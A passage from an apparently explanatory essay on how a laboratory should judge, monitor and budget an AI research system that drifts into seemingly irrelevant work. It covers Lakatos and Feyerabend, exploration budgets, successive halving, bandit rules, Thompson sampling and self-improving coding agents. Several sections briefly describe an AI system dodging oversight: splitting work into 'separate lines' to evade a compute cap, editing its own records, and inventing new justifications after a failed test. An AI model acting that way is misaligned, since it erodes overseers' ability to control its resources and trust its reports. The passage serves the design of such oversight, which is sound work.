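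Leniency also protects undeserving programmes as readily as deserving ones. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend says that evidence had in effect refuted the idea of a moving Earth when Copernicus's followers defended it. The idea could survive only if people treated it "with kindness", but they could have treated the older astronomy just as kindly. If a laboratory excuses the graph work's failures because that work may recover, it has the same reason to excuse every other line of research it has stopped.

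Feyerabend wanted people to be free to develop even outlandish ideas, rather than held to a stricter rule, partly because he thought this freedom was better for them. That is a reason to give scientists freedom, but it does little to help a laboratory decide how much computing to give a system that is meant to serve it.

### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos replies that Feyerabend confuses judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. Scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit its poor record. He writes that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He wants the scores of rival programmes publicly displayed at all times.

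As a rule about honesty, this works without a time limit. The battery system could work on graphs for years if its record clearly showed that it had made 12 predictions and got six right. But the laboratory also has to decide whether to keep funding the work, and the score doesn't settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. It says Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer to the dilemma, and it considers the problem still open.

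In one passage, Lakatos goes beyond appraisal. He says that journals should refuse to publish people who stick to a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse to fund them, though he accepts that such decisions need common sense and a chance of appeal. This is closer to what a laboratory needs, but it brings back the dilemma, because a foundation has to refuse the money on a particular date. The refusal also affects an AI system more than a scientist, because the system stops without computing power, whereas a scientist can often carry on in private without a grant.

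However, stopping an AI system's line of work can do less lasting harm than stopping a human programme. When a human programme loses its funding, it also loses its people, and their knowledge may go with them. With an AI system, the laboratory can store the theorems, the notes and a copy of the system, then restart from the same point if, say, another group finds a use for the same class of graphs. Stopping too early then only delays the work, provided somebody notices the opportunity.

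That somewhat weakens Feyerabend's objection to time limits. He is right that any limit will sometimes stop a line of research just before it recovers. But a laboratory without limits also funds all the lines that never recover, so having no limit isn't necessarily better. Philosophy doesn't settle how long the limit should be, because that is a practical question about costs.

### What could count against the graph work

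The battery laboratory can replace the claim that no record contradicts with several narrower ones. In week six, it could have the system write down the following, and store the record where the system can't edit it:

| Written down in week six | Would count against the detour |
|---|---|
| Which untested crystal in each pair conducts better, for pairs the old screening program can't tell apart | The predictions do no better than guessing |
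| Ten known crystals that the theorems should cover | Later versions drop these crystals and predict nothing new in return |
| The questions about batteries that the theorems should help answer, and who asked them | By week 20, the system has solved only problems that the graph work created |
| A result that would lead the system to give up the line | The result appears, and the system continues with a new justification |
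| Predictions from a copy of the system that kept screening compounds | The copy predicts new facts first, and the graph work explains them only afterwards |

These outcomes would show that the reasons the system gave in week six were wrong, though they wouldn't prove that the theorems will never help anyone. A system that has to keep finding new reasons has a degenerating record. A single failed row may be bad luck or a badly chosen test, so the laboratory should look at the whole record.

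The comparison in the last row may be too harsh in the first few weeks. Lakatos would protect a young programme from an established rival for a while, provided the young programme would count as progressive if the rival didn't exist. The graph work therefore needn't beat the screening program immediately. It could justify some more time by independently making correct predictions that the screening program also makes, as long as those predictions would have been surprising without the screening program.

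Wang and colleagues also use the word "degeneration" in their two-loop monitor, but they test for it differently from Lakatos. They examine the existing evidence for changing the question, while Lakatos examines what the change predicts. Their test has the advantage that it can produce a result on the day of the change, whereas novel predictions may take months to check.

However, a system can usually find some past evidence for whatever it is doing. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep collecting papers but barely change their hypotheses, whatever the papers contain. They propose making the agent label each piece of evidence as supporting, contradicting or uninformative for each hypothesis. If the battery system has logged 200 results and labelled none as contradicting the value of the graph work, the laboratory should suspect that no possible result would get that label.

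The two tests work better together. The laboratory could ask for past evidence when the system changes its question, then check the predictions that follow. The two-loop monitor limits how long an agent can go without justifying itself, but it doesn't set a deadline for the new work to succeed.

### Discoveries that a strict policy prevents

A laboratory that stops everything its monitor flags has a similar problem. It assumes that the stopped lines of research would not have led to anything valuable, and if nobody continues them, no record can show that this assumption is wrong.

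The laboratory can test this policy too, but only across many lines. Suppose the monitor flags 100 lines, and the laboratory picks 20 at random to continue for two years and stops the rest. If three of the 20 produce something an outside team uses, the best estimate is that 12 of the 80 stopped lines would have done so too. With so few lines, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about three to about 30. Even so, the laboratory would know that its strict policy probably loses some useful results, and could weigh that loss against the computing it saves.

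Because the laboratory picked the 20 lines at random, their results also test the claim that at least 10% of such lines succeed within two years. Three successes would fit that claim. No successes would be weak evidence against it, and the laboratory would need results from more lines before rejecting it.

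## How long should a line of work that looks irrelevant be allowed to run?

A laboratory can let a detour run without committing to it indefinitely if it decides in advance how much computing the detour may use and when someone will review it. Nobody has to know at the start whether the graph work is drift, because if it is, the laboratory loses at most the computing it set aside.

### The parts of an exploration budget

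Suppose the battery laboratory measures computing in units, and one unit runs one line of work for a week. Its budget for unexplained work could have five parts:

- a cap of 10 units on any line with no known use
- a limit of 15% of all computing on such lines together, so that many cheap detours can't crowd out the screening of compounds
- reviews after 3, 6 and 10 units, which neither the system nor its supporters can postpone
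- a list, written before the work starts, of the evidence reviewers will ask for
- an archive of theorems, notes and working copies of the system, from which the laboratory can revive a line it has stopped

Reviewers can reasonably ask for more each time, because the line has had longer to produce something:

| Review | Evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 units | The theorems still cover the graphs of real crystals | Stop and archive |
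| After 6 units | Recorded predictions about untested crystals do better than guessing | Allow one short extension for a named measurement, or stop |
| After 10 units | Another project has used a result | Stop, and revive the line if someone needs it |

A system could evade the cap by calling every new theorem a separate line, so the laboratory should count the resources used by offshoots toward the original line's cap. A revived line should also keep its earlier total. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a research agent from Huawei that works this way. When the agent returns to an archived state, its total still includes everything it has used since saving that state.

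### What patience costs

Suppose the laboratory starts 100 lines that each take 10 units to finish. Four are productive, but only two of those have a result by the 3-unit review, and none of the other 96 lines do. If the laboratory stops every line without a result at that point, it uses 3 units on each of 98 lines and 10 on each of the other two, for a total of 314 units and two successes. Running every line to the end uses 1,000 units and produces four successes. The two extra successes therefore take 686 more units, or 343 each.

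The right amount of patience depends on what a success is worth. At 200 units per success, the laboratory should stop the silent lines early, and at 500 it should run them all. In between, a later cut-off may be best. Suppose one of the two slow lines produces a result by the 6-unit review and the other only near the end:

| Rule | Total cost | Successes | Cost of the extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
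| Stop silent lines at 3 units | 314 | 2 | – |
| Stop silent lines at 6 units | 612 | 3 | 298 |
| Run everything | 1,000 | 4 | 388 |

If the laboratory has plenty of equally good ideas waiting, patience looks worse. With 1,000 units and the strict rule, the laboratory could start about 318 lines and expect 6.4 successes instead of four. Patience is then better only if a slow success is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as a quick one. According to the stepping-stone argument, the routes to ambitious results are the hardest to recognise. That gives some reason to expect slow successes to be worth more, but it doesn't establish how much more.

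Better evidence can let a laboratory wait for slow lines with far fewer resources. Suppose both slow lines pass the check on crystal graphs at 3 units, and so do a quarter of the 96 unproductive lines. The laboratory then continues 26 silent lines instead of 98. The two extra successes take 182 units, or 91 each, plus whatever the checks require.

### Successive halving

Computer scientists have several rules for moving a budget between candidates as results come in. Successive halving gives every candidate an equal share, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors until one is left. With eight lines and 24 units, each of the three rounds costs 8 units:

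| Round | Lines still running | Units for each line | Each line's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Running all eight lines for 7 units each would take 56 units in total. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used the method to choose settings for training machine-learning models. It typically reached the same accuracy as simpler methods about ten times faster.

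Jamieson and Talwalkar also give a condition under which an early comparison is safe. Suppose two lines will end with scores of 80 and 60, a gap of 20. The better line is sure to be ahead once each score is less than 10 points from its final value. A productive detour breaks this condition, because its score may still be zero at the first cut. They point out that if nobody knows how fast the scores settle, no candidate can be ruled out as the best, however bad it looks.

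Early results can mislead even in ordinary machine learning. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, plotted the error rates of standard learning methods against the amount of training data. About 14% of the curves had significant irregularities, such as error rising with more data. Successive halving, which drops the weakest methods after each round of training, almost always picked the best or second best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often for five whose curves crossed frequently.

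One remedy is to rank candidates by a forecast of their final performance, as *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) does. But the forecasting model learns from complete performance curves of similar candidates, and the laboratory has none for theorems.

Hyperband is another remedy for not knowing when to cut. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that Hyperband runs successive halving several times, starting some runs with many candidates on small budgets and others with fewer candidates on larger budgets. A laboratory could copy this by giving most new lines 1 unit before the first cut and a few lines 6 units. Slow lines in the second group would at least survive long enough for someone to judge them.

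### When to abandon a line for another

*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) studies options whose rewards grow as more effort goes into them, and gives choosing a research area as an example. Suppose one option yields no reward for the first half of the available time and high rewards after that, while the others never yield any. Nobody can tell the good option from the bad ones until it is too late to benefit much.

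They therefore assume diminishing returns, where each further step of effort raises the payoff by no more than the previous step did. Even then, with 100 options, no rule can guarantee an average of more than 30% of what the best option would have earned if chosen from the start.

Their own rule picks an option at random and stays with it as long as:

current payoff ≥ m × (t / T)

Here m is the best option's final payoff, t is the time spent on the current option, and T is the total time available. If m is 10 and T is 50 weeks, an option must pay at least 2 in week 10. Once it falls short, the rule is to switch to another random option. The graph work would fail in the first week, when it pays nothing.

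In *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) raise t/T to a power that suits the problem. If good options tend to produce rewards early, a power of 0.5 increases the week-ten requirement to about 4.5, so the rule drops weak options sooner and can give a stronger guarantee. They also show how to tune the power using complete records of similar past problems. Both versions assume that the largest improvements come first, and a deceptive problem reverses that order.

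### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling never drops an option outright. It dates from 1933, when, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), Thompson proposed it for allocating treatments in medical trials. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe it as a way to balance using what already works against gathering information that may help later. For lines of research that either succeed or fail at each step, it works like this:

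1. Count each line's successes, s, and failures, f.
2. For each line, draw a random success rate from the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which is wide when there are few results and narrows as they accumulate.
3. Fund the line with the highest draw for one more step.
4. Update that line's counts and repeat.

This method chooses each line with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Suppose the screening program has succeeded in six of ten steps and the graph work in none of two. The graph work then has about a 10% chance of getting the next step. After ten failures and no successes, its chance falls to about 0.2%, or once in 500 steps, so it gets almost no computing even though it can still be chosen.

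This version assumes that a line's success rate stays the same, so failures in the first weeks count fully against it later. That assumption is reasonable for a medical treatment but poor for a line of research whose early steps can't succeed by the measure in use.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces the problem by pooling an agent's results with those of its descendants to estimate the agent's clade metaproductivity. The version that Liu and colleagues adopted also uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to test an existing agent or create a new one next.

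### Testing in stages

The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money by reserving its longer tests for promising coding agents. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues first gave each new agent 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed got 50 more. Only an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two got another 140, for a total of 200.

This assumes that results on the first few tasks predict results on the rest, but a small sample predicts them only roughly. On the second benchmark, Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to get a longer test. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will fail to do so about 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% will pass about 15% of the time.

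Mistakes like these do limited damage in the Darwin Gödel Machine because the stages determine only how much testing an agent gets, and even a low-scoring agent can become a parent. The battery laboratory could likewise separate how much to spend on a line of work from whether to let it continue. It could withhold expensive experiments from the graph work but still let it use a little computing.

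### Judging a change before running it

Even staged tests are expensive when a system proposes many changes. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) had a language model compare each new version of a coding agent with up to ten strong earlier versions before the longer tests. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a 50-task test cost $6. The search could build on versions the model rated highly before their test results came in. With one set of models, its best agent solved 31.1% of the full Polyglot benchmark after 224 hours of processor time, compared with 30.5% after 347 hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

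Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, used a simple formula instead of a language model to forecast scores. They fitted it to the results of 96 tested edits, using the parent agent's score and eight numbers that summarise the edit. Its forecasts correlated only weakly with measured scores (0.18 to 0.34).

The forecasts still helped somewhat. With GPT-4o and the same total number of tests, the search found an agent that solved 87.0% of new problems on one benchmark, compared with 84.2% for a search that considered only the parent's score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection method reached 85.1%, but its difference from 87.0% could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the formula and the Huxley-Gödel method performed almost equally well.

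Both papers are about doing well on coding tests for less money. The graph work would probably rank last in a forecast of next week's test score, so a laboratory that rationed computing by such forecasts would be unintentionally choosing the strict policy.

### Research agents with a deadline

Huawei's agent has 24 hours for each task. It saves its whole workspace whenever it gets a result it can check. At intervals, it decides whether to continue from its current position or an archived one, and whether to change direction. A separate controller reviews running jobs and can let a job continue, grant a limited extension tied to measurable progress, or stop the job after saving anything reusable.

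On 22 machine-learning competitions, the full system won a medal in 80% of attempts. That rate fell to 67% without the step that chooses where to resume, and to 70% without the controller. Keeping the archive also took fairly little storage. For 33 tasks, saving only the changes between states used 189 gibibytes, compared with 2,205 for complete copies.

One result shows how a review at a fixed time can misjudge a slow line of work. The researchers replayed seven of the agent's past decisions, with four options at each decision and four hours for each replay. At one decision, the agent had returned to an archived state and changed direction. All three replays of that choice ended with worse scores than they started with, partly because the runs were unstable. But in the original run, the same choice had led to a better result after 5.26 hours, which a review at four hours would have missed.

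Du and Chung worried about the opposite error, that agents without a score to follow would give up too early. They added a supervisor and periodic reflection to Station to keep its agents exploring. On two tasks where the researchers had no paper for comparison, some of the agents' discoveries closely matched findings that people reported after the models' knowledge cutoff. Persistence can therefore be worthwhile even without intermediate scores, though these matches don't show how much of the exploration led nowhere.

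None of these experiments tested whether a budget or a review catches drift. Researchers judged the coding agents and Huawei's agent by benchmark scores, medals, time and cost, and tested successive halving on how quickly it finds a good candidate. In every case they had already fixed what counted as success, so a system that kept improving a score nobody cared about any more would pass every review.

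### Limits on change instead of time

Sheth and colleagues propose novelty budgets, which limit how much each artifact may differ from the last, and complexity budgets, which limit how much more complicated it may be. Both are meant to ensure that people can still follow and evaluate the work.

In the battery example, a limit of 0.2 on the distance between one week's work and the next would have stopped the system only in week two. That would have been a good time to ask why it was turning crystals into graphs. A complexity budget might allow five new definitions before a mathematician has to confirm that they make sense, which would slow the system to the speed at which people can check its work.

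The proposal comes without an experiment or recommended limits. Neither budget would catch endless simple variants of one compound.

Sheth and colleagues also want limits on computing that adapt as the work proceeds, because open-ended systems can run for a long time before they produce anything useful. Their example is FunSearch, an AI system that searches for programs. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into containers. The example also shows the danger of a tight cap, since stopping at half a million iterations would have halved the computing but missed the result.

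### A portfolio at Lila Sciences

Kenneth Stanley now leads a nine-person team working on open-endedness at Lila Sciences, a company that builds automated laboratories run by AI. His co-author Joel Lehman is on the team. In Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Lehman says the team has "a portfolio of risk", with some projects highly ambitious and others more likely to succeed. A colleague, David D'Ambrosio, describes short-term work that helps "pay the bills", medium-term work on integration, and long-term work that a startup wouldn't usually fund. D'Ambrosio also says a grounded goal helps focus the research.

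This resembles a budget with a share for unexplained work, and it suggests that leading defenders of the stepping-stone argument don't put all their resources into speculative work far from the original goal. But the profile is the company's own account, and it includes no budget shares, caps, review dates or test for drift.

It does include a story relevant to the archive. As a student intern at another company, team member Thomas Sheppard kept analysing some odd synthetic diamonds that he was supposed to throw away as low quality, and they turned out to be the samples the company needed. One story can't show how many rejected batches really were junk. But keeping a box of odd diamonds takes far fewer resources than making more of them, and storing a graph theorem after its computing budget has run out takes far fewer than continuing to work on it.
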